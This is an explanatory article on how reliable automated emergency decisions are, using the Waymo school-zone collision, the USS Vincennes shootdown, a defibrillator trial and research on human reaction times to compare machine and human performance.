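# Garbage in, garbage out: how reliable are automated decisions in safety-critical, split-second control?

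## Background: control decisions made faster than a person can intervene

In split-second control, the time left to act is shorter than, or close to, the time a person needs to perceive a hazard, decide what to do and act. Automatic emergency braking in cars is the most familiar example. Others are flight-envelope protection (software that keeps an aircraft within the speeds and angles at which it can fly), collision avoidance, missile defence, and implanted defibrillators, which detect lethal heart rhythms and deliver a shock. When these systems run automatically, a program reads sensors and commands a device without anyone approving the command first.

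### One braking decision

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the official account so far. The car had an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions, without a person supervising. The car was empty and travelling at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car braked, hit her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries.

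After the girl appeared, information had to pass through four steps, which together make up the control loop, before the brakes gripped. Each step takes time, and at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) the car travels about three-quarters of a metre every tenth of a second. The NTSB account gives no timings, so the delays below are round figures chosen only to show how they add up.

| Step | What happens | Where the delay comes from | Assumed delay | Distance covered |
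|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Cameras, radar and lidar (a scanning laser rangefinder) take readings | Readings come at intervals, and a child may appear just after one | 0.05 s | 0.4 m |
| State estimate | Software computes the position, speed and direction of surrounding objects | A single reading may be noise, and measuring movement can take several | 0.10 s | 0.8 m |
| Controller | A program turns the estimate into a command | Computation | 0.05 s | 0.4 m |
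| Actuator | The brakes carry out the command | Brake pressure takes time to build | 0.15 s | 1.1 m |
| Total | | | 0.35 s | 2.7 m |

The car then travels another 4.1 metres before it stops, assuming hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for a dry road. The loop keeps running while the car brakes, because each change of speed produces new readings and a new estimate. Real systems divide the work into more steps. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists six modules for a lidar-based vehicle: raw data processing, perception, localization (working out where the vehicle is), prediction of what other road users will do, path planning, and vehicle control. All six must finish within strict time limits, and a late answer can be as dangerous as a wrong one.

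Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also modelled a fully attentive human driver in the same situation and estimated that the driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If car and driver braked equally hard and reached her at the same spot, the difference between 14 and 6 mph would mean that the car braked over about 2.3 metres more, having started about 0.3 seconds earlier. Waymo's speeds cannot be checked against the preliminary NTSB account, which gives no impact speed.

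The comparison also depends on the benchmark driver, the human performance used to judge the machine. Waymo's research uses a demanding one, which *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes as a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone, would be an easier standard, and an expert could be a harder one.

### When a decision counts as split-second

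The definition compares two quantities. One is response time: the time from the moment a hazard can be perceived to the start of the action against it. The other is the time available. For a car closing on a fixed obstacle at distance *d*, with speed *v* and braking deceleration *a*, the time available is

*t* = *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*)

The first term is the time to impact if the car does not brake. The second accounts for the distance the car needs to stop. At 17 mph, with the braking assumed above, an obstacle 40 metres away leaves 4.7 seconds to start braking, and one 10 metres away leaves 0.8. A driver who needs a second to respond can stop in time in the first case but not the second. A machine with a delay of 0.35 seconds can stop in time in both. When *t* falls below the machine's own delay, braking can no longer prevent contact, though it still lowers the speed of impact, as it did in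 Santa Monica.

A decision can be fast or automated without meeting this definition. A bank's fraud filter may block a payment in milliseconds, but a clerk can release it an hour later with little harm done. An autopilot holding its height in calm air at 35,000 feet acts without anyone's approval, but the crew usually has time to notice a fault and take over. Whether a device meets the definition can also depend on the situation. Cruise control is ordinary automation on an empty road, but it meets the definition when another car cuts in.

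Having a person in the system therefore does not guarantee that the person can intervene. The Waymo car in Santa Monica had a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan. According to the NTSB, the agent called 911 after the collision and later gave the car directions to the kerb. Both actions were useful, but neither could have affected the braking. A safe state is a condition in which a system can stop acting without danger. A stationary car is often in one, so the Waymo car could at least wait where it was for instructions, but an aircraft in flight has no safe state.

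The time available also depends on what the driver, human or machine, did beforehand. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the crash. In its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency asks whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the children present. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, finds claims that a crash was unavoidable unconvincing once one asks how a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risk in the surroundings. He told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that such a driver would have adjusted earlier and avoided the panic stop. He also noted that old drivers have much better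 safety records than young ones despite slower reflexes.

Waymo's own figures give this objection some support. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15², or 225. A car that began to brake at the same point, equally hard, but from 15 mph would have stopped short of the place where the girl was hit. The car was well within the 25 mph limit there, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet before.

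### Missed and false activations

An emergency system can fail in two opposite ways. A missed activation, or false negative, is a failure to act when action was needed. A false activation, or false positive, is an action taken when none was needed, such as a car braking hard for a shadow on a motorway or a defibrillator shocking a healthy rhythm. The car in Santa Monica was right to brake but did so too late to prevent contact, so it fits neither category.

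If designers set a controller to brake at weaker signs of danger, it will miss fewer real hazards but stop more often for nothing. Because emergencies are rare, these false stops can outnumber the correct ones even when the error rate is low. Suppose a hypothetical system meets a million situations, ten of which call for emergency braking. If it catches 99 per cent of the real emergencies and wrongly brakes in one of every 10,000 harmless situations, it will brake correctly about ten times and falsely about a hundred times. A claim that a system is "99 per cent accurate" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which error the figure measures, and out of how many occasions.

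### Written rules and learned behaviour

Engineers can write the controller's behaviour down as rules. A simple rule might apply full braking whenever the gap ahead, divided by the closing speed, falls below one second. Anyone can read such a rule, argue about the threshold and work out in advance what the car will do for any given estimate. But a wrong estimate can still make the car brake too late. At 17 mph, the rule triggers at 7.6 metres, which is enough room to stop. If the state estimate overstates the gap by 4 metres, the rule triggers when the true gap is only 3.6 metres, and the car reaches the obstacle at about 6 mph even if the brakes act instantly.

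The alternative is to learn the behaviour from data. Developers collect many recorded scenes together with the right answer for each, and a training procedure adjusts a model's numerical settings until its outputs match those answers. The resulting model has no written rule for when the car will brake, so developers can test it on scenes but cannot read off its behaviour in a scene that nobody has tried. Ranjbar and colleagues name the main difficulties: learned components depend on their data and lack formal guarantees, rare and unsafe situations are scarce in the data, and performance may drop in unfamiliar conditions. A vehicle can combine both methods, for instance by using a learned model to recognise pedestrians and a written rule to set the braking.

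### "Garbage in, garbage out"

The phrase "garbage in, garbage out", often shortened to GIGO, means that a computation is only as good as its input data. The idea is much older than electronic computers. Charles Babbage, the English designer of mechanical calculating engines, recalled in his memoir *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864) that a member of the House of Lords and a member of the Commons had each asked him, "if you put into the machine wrong figures, will the right answers come out?" Babbage wrote that he could not rightly grasp the confusion of ideas behind the question.

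Quotations usually end there, but Babbage went on to explain that his Analytical Engine could be built so that, once it had received a question, a person could stop it at any turn and move every movable figure-wheel to another digit, and the next calculation would still be correct. He thought this property useless, since the owner ought to keep the engine locked under glass. Still, it distinguishes two faults that the slogan treats as one. The machine may be given a wrong question, or its figures may be disturbed after it has received the right one, and Babbage claimed a remedy only for the disturbance.

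The earliest known printed use of the phrase is in *The Hammond Times*, an Indiana newspaper, of 10 November 1957. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reproduces the article, which describes Army mathematicians and their new computers. In it, a specialist named William D. Mellin uses the term for badly written programs rather than bad data: "If the programmer made mistakes the machine will make mistakes." Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, reported that a consultant used the phrase in a business journal in 1959. By 1961 it was being used in its modern sense. *GIGO (1961)*, a posting to a linguists' mailing list, quotes Vice-Admiral John T. Hayward in the *Los Angeles Times* that July. The article described a computer giving its answer in milliseconds, and Hayward replied that garbage put in meant garbage out.

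Many accounts credit the phrase, on thin evidence, to George Fuechsel, who taught IBM customers to use the 305 RAMAC computer. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, 'Garbage In, Garbage Out'?* traces the credit to a comment Fuechsel left on a blog in 2004. He dated his own use to 1958 or 1959 and said he had always believed he coined the phrase, then added, "Did I?" In 2007 an anonymous editor stated the credit as fact on Wikipedia. A book repeated it three years later, and in 2011 the Wikipedia article began citing that book as its source. The 1957 article predates both of Fuechsel's dates, but Mellin did not claim to have invented the phrase. World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* concludes that nobody knows who did, and suggests the accountants' terms LIFO and FIFO (last in, first out; first in, first out) as a likely model for the abbreviation.

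Two early reactions to the slogan are directly relevant to control. In December 1961 W. E. Patton, a reader of the *Los Angeles Times*, complained that data-processing staff had coined "Gigo" to defend themselves, when a proper system should include controls on its input as well as its processing and output. In 1964, according to Word Histories, *The Cincinnati Enquirer* printed a longer version, GIGOAMS, short for "garbage in, garbage out, at machine speed".

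For a controller, bad input means data that misrepresent the world enough to make the wrong action appear correct. A two-centimetre error in a distance rarely does this, but a child missing from the state estimate is a very serious case. Mellin's older sense also applies to learned controllers, because faulty training data produce a faulty program, which may fail even when the sensors work perfectly.

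### Three arguments about trusting the machine

Three arguments account for much of the disagreement over split-second control. People seldom state them in full, so the versions below include the missing steps.

**The argument from speed**

1. Some emergencies leave less time than a person needs to perceive, decide and act.
2. In those emergencies a machine can begin to act sooner than a person.
3. The machine chooses the right action at least as often as the person would.
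4. Whichever of the two acts sooner, and chooses no worse, should have the decision.
5. Therefore the machine should decide in those emergencies.

Waymo reasons this way when it says the difference between 14 mph and under 6 mph demonstrates its system's safety benefit. This comparative argument requires only that the machine be quicker than the benchmark driver and make choices that are no worse.

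**The argument from bad input**

1. A controller's output depends on its input.
2. In the field, the input is sometimes wrong or missing.
3. The controller cannot notice or repair the fault in the time left.
4. No person can step in during that time.
5. Therefore the decision is unreliable when it matters most.

Premise 4 follows from the first premise of the argument from speed. The shortage of time seems to favour the machine, but it also prevents a person from correcting it, so someone can accept much of both arguments. Premise 2 covers faults ranging from a blocked sensor to a false reading that looks normal.

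**The argument from validation**

1. People should not trust a system with a safety decision until there is proof that it is safe enough.
2. Testing before use cannot supply that proof.
3. Nothing else available before use can supply it.
4. Therefore trust is premature.

"Proof" here means evidence strong enough to support a stated level of safety, not a mathematical demonstration. The second premise depends on serious failures being rare and therefore hard to find by trial. Ranjbar and colleagues argue for a version of it, saying that an autonomous vehicle's many sensors, interfaces and software components can produce rare failures that traditional testing cannot fully uncover. People who state the argument briefly tend to leave out premise 3, but the conclusion does not follow without it. An engineer might accept that test driving alone will never be enough and still look for the missing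 evidence elsewhere, such as in the system's design or in a limited, supervised first use.

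## How people decide when they have seconds or less

The argument from speed compares machines with people, so it depends on how quickly and how well people act in an emergency. A driver has to perceive the hazard, decide what to do, and then move a foot to the brake or turn the wheel.

### When the clock starts

Researchers disagree about when to start timing. The American highway officials' association, AASHTO (1994), defines brake reaction time in its road-design guide as the interval between recognising a hazard ahead and applying the brakes, including the decision to stop. Response time, as defined earlier, starts sooner, when the hazard can first be perceived. A driver who looks away for a second as a hazard appears therefore has a longer response time but may have the same brake reaction time.

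Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, describes a 1986 study by Olson and Sivak in which drivers met an obstacle, then returned to the scene and pointed out where they had first seen it. Their answers set the moment of perception, but by then the drivers knew the obstacle was there, so they may have placed their first sight of it too early.

Complex movements take longer than simple ones, and practice shortens movement time. According to Visual Expert, strong emotional arousal speeds up large movements but impairs fine ones, which should favour stamping on a brake over steering precisely through a gap.

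A slow response can also be deliberate. *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* (2014) discusses measurements of drivers approaching a traffic light as it turned yellow. Those further from the light took longer to brake, probably because they had room to wait. The paper therefore distinguishes how quickly drivers responded from how quickly they could have responded, and only the second measures their ability.

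### How long drivers take

The best-known estimates of brake reaction times come from Green's 2000 review. As summarised in *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016), the review found that expectation matters most, with drivers responding about twice as fast to a fully expected event as to a surprise. The table also includes estimates from two other sources. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* combines four studies of braking, and *SAVeD* (Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2025) quotes typical ranges from earlier work, mostly controlled experiments and simulator studies.

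| Situation | Time to respond | Distance covered at 30 mph | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, event fully expected | 0.70–0.75 s | 9–10 m | Green, in Markkula and colleagues |
| Braking, unexpected but common event, such as brake lights ahead | 1.25 s | 17 m | Green, in Markkula and colleagues |
| Braking, surprise, such as something entering the car's path | 1.5 s | 20 m | Green, in Markkula and colleagues |
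| Braking, unexpected object | 1.1 s (mean) | 15 m | *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* |
| Braking, typical range | 0.8–1.3 s | 11–17 m | Zhai and colleagues |
| Steering, typical range | 0.6–1.2 s | 8–16 m | Zhai and colleagues |

The spread in response times matters as much as the average. At 30 mph, a driver at the slow end of the typical braking range travels almost 7 metres further before braking than one at the fast end, enough to separate a near miss from a serious collision. Drivers may begin steering slightly sooner than braking, but the two ranges overlap too much for these figures to show whether they do. Zhai and colleagues also report that cars with driver-assistance systems began to evade an average of 1.07 seconds before impact, but this cannot be compared with the time a human takes to respond to a hazard.

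Green's figures soon drew an objection from another researcher, Summala, who pointed to evidence that drivers respond to highly unexpected events in a second or less if the situation is urgent enough. Markkula and colleagues tested the effect of urgency on recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses. They measured urgency by how fast the vehicle ahead appeared to grow. If *θ* is the angle the vehicle fills in the driver's view and *θ̇* is the rate at which that angle increases, then

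urgency = *θ̇*/*θ*

Urgency, the rate at which an object's image grows divided by the image's size, is approximately one divided by the time to collision. Suppose a driver is closing at 10 metres per second on a car 1.8 metres wide. At 60 metres, the car spans 0.03 radians and grows by 0.005 radians per second, so the urgency is 0.17 and the time to collision is six seconds. At 20 metres, the car looks three times as wide but grows nine times as fast, so the urgency is 0.5 and the time to collision is two seconds.

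Drivers typically began braking less than a second after the urgency of the situation reached a threshold. When the situation was more urgent, they braked sooner and pressed the pedal harder and faster. Markkula and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent slowness in older studies comes from timing drivers from an event such as a brake light, when drivers are responding to the car ahead appearing larger as they close in on it. A driver who brakes 1.5 seconds after the brake light comes on may have needed only half that time once the danger became obvious.

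This is good evidence about real emergencies, but it covers only rear-end conflicts that became serious, so it leaves out drivers who noticed trouble early and slowed gently. The ability to respond quickly also does not help a driver who is not looking. The researchers had to exclude 11 events because the driver's eyes were still off the road when they crashed or came closest to crashing.

Many conflicts have no brake light or other clear starting signal. A cyclist may drift towards a car's lane over several seconds. Researchers at Waymo argue in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022) that traditional perception-response times do not suit such cases. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes their alternative, which treats a response as a change of belief. The driver expects the cyclist to ride straight and acts once enough evidence builds up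 against that expectation. Any benchmark driver, including the attentive one that Waymo modelled for the Santa Monica collision, depends on when such a model starts timing the response.

### Trading accuracy for speed

A driver who waits for more evidence will make fewer mistakes but leave less room to stop. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold. For a choice between braking and carrying on, the total *x* changes in each short interval Δ*t* by

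Δ*x* = *μ*Δ*t* + *σ*√(Δ*t*)·*ε*

Here *μ* is the average strength of the evidence, *σ* is the amount of noise, and *ε* is a random number drawn afresh each time from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The person brakes if *x* reaches +*B* and carries on if it reaches −*B*. When the total starts at zero, the model gives

error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2*μB*/*σ*²))

mean decision time = (*B*/*μ*)·tanh(*μB*/*σ*²)

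tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in the brackets grows. In a harmless scene the evidence points the other way, so *μ* has the opposite sign. The same error rate then applies to unnecessary braking.

This example uses *μ* = 2, *σ* = 1 and *B* = 1, with time in seconds. These values are invented to show the pattern, not measured from drivers.

| Driver | Mean decision time, real hazard | Missed hazards | False braking in harmless scenes |
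|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.48 s | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Threshold halved | 0.19 s | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Evidence twice as strong | 0.25 s | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Expecting a hazard (total starts halfway to "brake") | 0.25 s | 0.2% | 13.5% |

Halving the threshold saves 0.29 seconds, or about 4 metres of travel at 30 mph, but errors rise from about one decision in 56 to one in eight. If perceiving and moving together take another half-second, the whole response shortens from 0.98 to 0.69 seconds.

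The other two rows may explain the road data. Urgency supplies stronger evidence, so a driver can be both faster and more accurate. Expectation also makes the driver faster and reduces missed hazards, but it sharply increases false braking. This trade-off can still be worthwhile outside a school, where a hazard is more likely and a needless touch of the brakes does little harm, but it is a poor one when the action cannot be undone, as with firing a missile.

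Markkula and colleagues suggest that accumulating evidence could explain what they observed, but so could a simpler process in which the driver reacts when the growing image of the vehicle ahead crosses a threshold. The version above simplifies a real approach by keeping the strength of the evidence constant, whereas the image grows faster as the gap closes. It also gives the driver only two options, when steering may be a third.

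### Expert intuition

In the model, people weigh the evidence afresh for every decision. Experienced people often seem instead to recognise the situation and know at once what to do. In 1986, the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting crews made decisions under time pressure. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes the result.

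The fire commanders usually considered only one option, although Klein's team had expected them to save time by comparing just two. A commander recognised the fire as a familiar type, which brought a plausible action to mind, and then imagined carrying it out. If the action seemed likely to work, the commander ordered it. If it had a flaw, the commander tried to adjust it, and moved on to the next most plausible action only if that failed. Klein called this the recognition-primed decision model. The approach grew out of research on chess masters, who can recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and often see a strong move without calculating every alternative.

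The study gives a good account of how commanders decide, but weaker evidence of how often they are right. Researchers in this tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and their history of success, because few jobs have a measure of skill like a chess rating. The process the model describes also takes time. Recognition is automatic, but imagining the outcome is deliberate and takes effort, so a driver with one second may think of an action without having time to check it.

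Daniel Kahneman, Klein's co-author, had spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuitive judgement. The two expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions that must hold before anyone should trust an expert's intuition:

1. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what is happening or about to happen.
2. The person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

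Feeling confident in an intuition doesn't make it reliable. Kahneman and Klein found no inner signal that lets people tell a skilled intuition from a mistaken one, and even experts can feel sure of judgements for which they have no skill.

Closing on a slower car meets the first condition well, because the car's image grows faster as the gap runs out. It meets the second only in part, because drivers practise gentle braking every day and get immediate feedback, but few ever practise braking as hard as the car can. Kahneman and Klein consider firefighting a fairly regular environment, though a commander's experience may not cover a skyscraper with unusual structural damage. Imagined or simulated cases can supply some of the missing practice, and the fire commanders drew on both real and virtual experience.

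Drivers have a harder time learning to anticipate a child stepping out from behind a parked car. A nearby school or a line of waiting cars may be a good cue, but a driver can pass these too fast hundreds of times without hitting anyone. Each uneventful trip makes the speed seem safe. Kahneman and Klein call environments with misleading feedback "wicked". Their example is a doctor who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues and, because he did not wash his hands, gave them the disease he had predicted.

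Kahneman and Klein also expect algorithms to do clearly better than people when the cues are so faint that people use them inconsistently, and when the task is so predictable that the main danger is a lapse of attention. Following another car on a motorway is close to the second case.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had a radar that could track many aircraft at once. The disaster led the US Navy to fund research into decisions under stress, and it helped bring together the researchers who study expert intuition in real-world settings.

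For the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles struck it at 13,500 feet. But 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, the sailor responsible for coordinating tactical information began reporting that the airliner was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing.

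The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment across the control room. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire, but General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, judged that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

The crew had already identified the aircraft as an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, and Flight 655 sent its civilian code throughout. An operator on the Vincennes also received a single military reply, of a type the crew associated with F-14s. The most likely source was a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport Flight 655 had just left. The operator had set his equipment to query that area and had to move the setting by hand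 to follow a departing aircraft.

The crew had other reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the 4 July holiday, and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. In the previous month, American ships in the region had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, with 125 challenges going to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet airliners were common in the area, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week that July. In drift-diffusion terms, the crew's expectations started them much closer to "hostile" than to "harmless".

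Two medical officers who advised the inquiry suggested that the sailor had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which the mind rejects information that conflicts with the story it expects. The officer advising on air defence passed the sailor's reports to the captain without checking them against the display in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," the officer testified. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude in real time.

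The stray transponder reply was a misleading input, and there may have been another, although this is often told as a case of correct data and mistaken judgement. Cox (2018), a Navy historian, says in *The Fog of War* that the computer had given the airliner a new track number, 4131. The captain asked about its old number, 4474, which now belonged to an American jet descending towards its carrier, and was correctly told that the jet was "descending". The radar measurements were right, but the track number he used referred to the wrong aircraft. This could explain part of the confusion, but not the failure to look at the altitude display, which should have taken a few seconds. The crew had at least 20.

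The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report settled the decision, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Both considered the captain's decision reasonable given what he had been told.

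Commander David Carlson of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. According to Cox, he aimed his ship's missile radar at it, expecting a fighter to react, and it did not. It sent out no signals typical of an F-14 and kept climbing, so Carlson correctly judged it to be an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. Carlson was not directing a gun battle, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows that the available information could support the correct judgement.

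Kahneman and Klein count warfare among the environments that have real regularities despite their uncertainty. The Vincennes fell short on the second condition. The crew had trained extensively, including in picking out threats among ordinary air traffic, but the ship had never been in combat. The captain told the inquiry that he had had the highest possible confidence in key members of his team.

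### What people do better

Koopman's criticism of the Waymo car in Santa Monica was mainly about anticipation. Anticipation shortens response times; by Green's figures, people respond to an expected event in half the time they take to respond to a surprise. Kahneman and Klein also report that fire commanders could anticipate how flames would spread and notice signs that a house was about to collapse. This evidence shows that experienced people anticipate events and benefit from doing so, but it includes no comparison with a machine given the same view.

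The evidence for reading context is strongest in medicine. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but interviewers identified the cues by taking them through specific cases. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings. Carlson's judgement, in air defence, is closer to split-second control but is only one example.

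Skilled people can also notice when something makes no sense, such as an instrument reading that conflicts with everything else. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise anomalies as a mark of expertise, and cite accounts of doctors who realise that a patient fits no familiar diagnosis. Those accounts do not show how often doctors miss such cases. On the Vincennes, a spoken report contradicted a working display, and the officer best placed to notice did not look at the display. People may also become less watchful when an algorithm is in charge, which makes it harder for them to take over. After noticing an anomaly, the doctors search deliberately for the true diagnosis, which a driver with one second left has no time to do.

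## Whether machines decide more accurately than people

The argument from speed holds only if a machine responds sooner than a person and chooses at least as well. Its supporters often add that fewer people get hurt when the machine is in charge. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A timing test can show that a machine responds sooner than a person, but not that it classifies situations better. A smoke alarm responds sooner than a sleeping person but also goes off for burnt toast. To compare accuracy, researchers need to count missed and false activations for both the machine and people. To compare outcomes, they need figures such as injuries per mile. A slow, cautious driverless car might have fewer crashes than people do even if it handled emergencies worse, because it would face fewer of them.

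### Why a high accuracy figure can mislead

Suppose a car has 100,000 encounters with other road users, and ten are emergencies that call for hard braking. Its system brakes in 99 per cent of the emergencies (its sensitivity) and needlessly in 0.1 per cent of the harmless encounters. The table compares this system with a more cautious setting and one that never brakes.

| Setting | Correct activations | Missed emergencies | False activations | Share of activations that are correct | Overall accuracy |
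|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (99% sensitivity, 0.1% false) | 9.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 9% | 99.900% |
| Cautious (90% sensitivity, 0.01% false) | 9 | 1 | 10 | 47% | 99.989% |
| Never brakes | 0 | 10 | 0 | – | 99.990% |

The sensitive system follows the pattern described earlier, with about ten false stops for every correct one. The system that never brakes has the highest overall accuracy, meaning the share of all encounters handled correctly, although it misses every emergency.

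If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-activation rate and *p* the proportion of encounters that are real emergencies, then

share of activations that are correct = *sp*/(*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If one encounter in 10,000 is an emergency, 9 per cent of the sensitive system's activations are correct. That rises to 91 per cent if one in 100 is an emergency, and to 99.9 per cent on a test track where half are. The device is the same in all three cases, so testers can infer little from a test result about false alarms on the road unless they also know how common emergencies are there.

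The better setting depends on how much harm each error does. Switching from cautious to sensitive prevents 0.9 missed emergencies and adds 90 false stops, so it is worthwhile if a missed emergency does more than 100 times as much harm as a false stop. That is plausible on a quiet street, where a false stop may only jolt the passengers, but less clear on a motorway, where a lorry close behind could hit the car.

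These figures are per encounter, but a controller makes many decisions during each one. A controller that checks the scene ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a false-activation rate of 0.1 per cent per decision would mean 36 needless stops an hour. Designers can reduce this by requiring several readings in a row to agree. If errors were independent, three in a row would occur once in a billion decisions. In practice, one shadow or reflection can affect every reading for a second or more, so requiring agreement helps less than this, and each extra reading takes time.

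Police record crashes but not needless braking, so how often people brake needlessly on ordinary roads is mostly unknown. This makes it difficult to compare their false-activation rate with a machine's.

### When a slower device does better

Implanted defibrillators usually have more time to decide than cars do. If the heart rate stays above a set limit for a set time, the device responds with rapid pacing pulses or a shock. Some fast rhythms are harmless, and some dangerous ones stop by themselves.

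The MADIT-RIT trial randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. Moss and colleagues (2012) reported the results in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*.

| Setting | When the device treats | Patients whose first treatment was inappropriate | Patients whose first treatment was appropriate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
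| Conventional | After 2.5 s at 170–199 beats per minute, or 1 s at 200 or more | 20% | 22% | 34 of 514 |
| High-rate | After 2.5 s at 200 or more only | 4% | 9% | 16 of 500 |
| Delayed | After 60 s at 170–199, 12 s at 200–249, or 2.5 s at 250 or more | 5% | 6% | 21 of 486 |

Both new settings cut inappropriate treatment by about three-quarters. The high-rate group also had less than half as many deaths as the conventional group, a statistically significant difference. The delayed group had fewer deaths too, but that difference was just short of statistical significance.

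The high-rate setting also reduced appropriate treatments. Judged by correct activations alone, the conventional setting was better because it treated dangerous rhythms more often. But many of those rhythms would probably have ended without help, and the patients who received more treatment did not live longer. The trial did not establish why fewer patients died under the high-rate setting. One possibility is that unnecessary treatment can itself harm the heart. Only 71 patients in the trial died, and Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded it.

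Waiting helped because most patients could tolerate a fast rhythm for several seconds or longer. The trial shows that acting sooner and more often can make outcomes worse, but it gives no reason to delay a car's brakes. The car in the earlier example, 10 metres from an obstacle at 17 mph, has only 0.8 seconds to begin braking.

### Which driver to compare with

The average driver is the easiest benchmark to measure, because police crash records already cover everyone on the road, including drunk and exhausted drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that beating the average driver is too low a standard. The site, which campaigns for alternatives to driving, would rather compare robotaxis with public transport, and cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. That comparison matters to a city deciding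 what to fund, but it has no bearing on whether a person or a machine should control the brakes of a car already on the road.

Waymo's stricter benchmark is the attentive driver already mentioned, which it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a model driver whose response time and evasive manoeuvres are based on data from human drivers. The researchers simulate three responses (braking, swerving left and swerving right) and count whichever turns out best, though a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome.

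Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver performs at this level, since everyone looks away from the road at times. They also tested the model on reconstructions of fatal collisions, in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, and it prevented 84 per cent of the serious-injury risk. A machine that matches the model in an emergency is doing well by human standards, and Waymo uses the model as a pass mark in its scenario tests.

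The tests begin with another road user doing something surprising, so they measure how well the car responds. They provide less evidence about whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly beforehand. They also leave out sensor failures, which Waymo examines by other methods. Waymo designed both the benchmark and the car, though it has published the model for others to criticise.

### Santa Monica in numbers

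Waymo's case in the Santa Monica collision rests on two impact speeds, under 6 mph for its car and 14 mph for the modelled attentive driver. A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v*₀ to *v*₁ travels

distance = (*v*₀² − *v*₁²)/(2*a*)

At a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, a common estimate of the most a passenger car can manage on a dry road, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.16 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.16 metres. The Waymo car's head start would therefore have been 2 metres, or about 0.26 seconds, close to the earlier estimate of 0.3 seconds for slightly weaker braking.

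That is a real advantage if Waymo's figures are right, because impact energy rises with the square of speed. A car at 14 mph carries more than five times as much energy as the same car at 6 mph.

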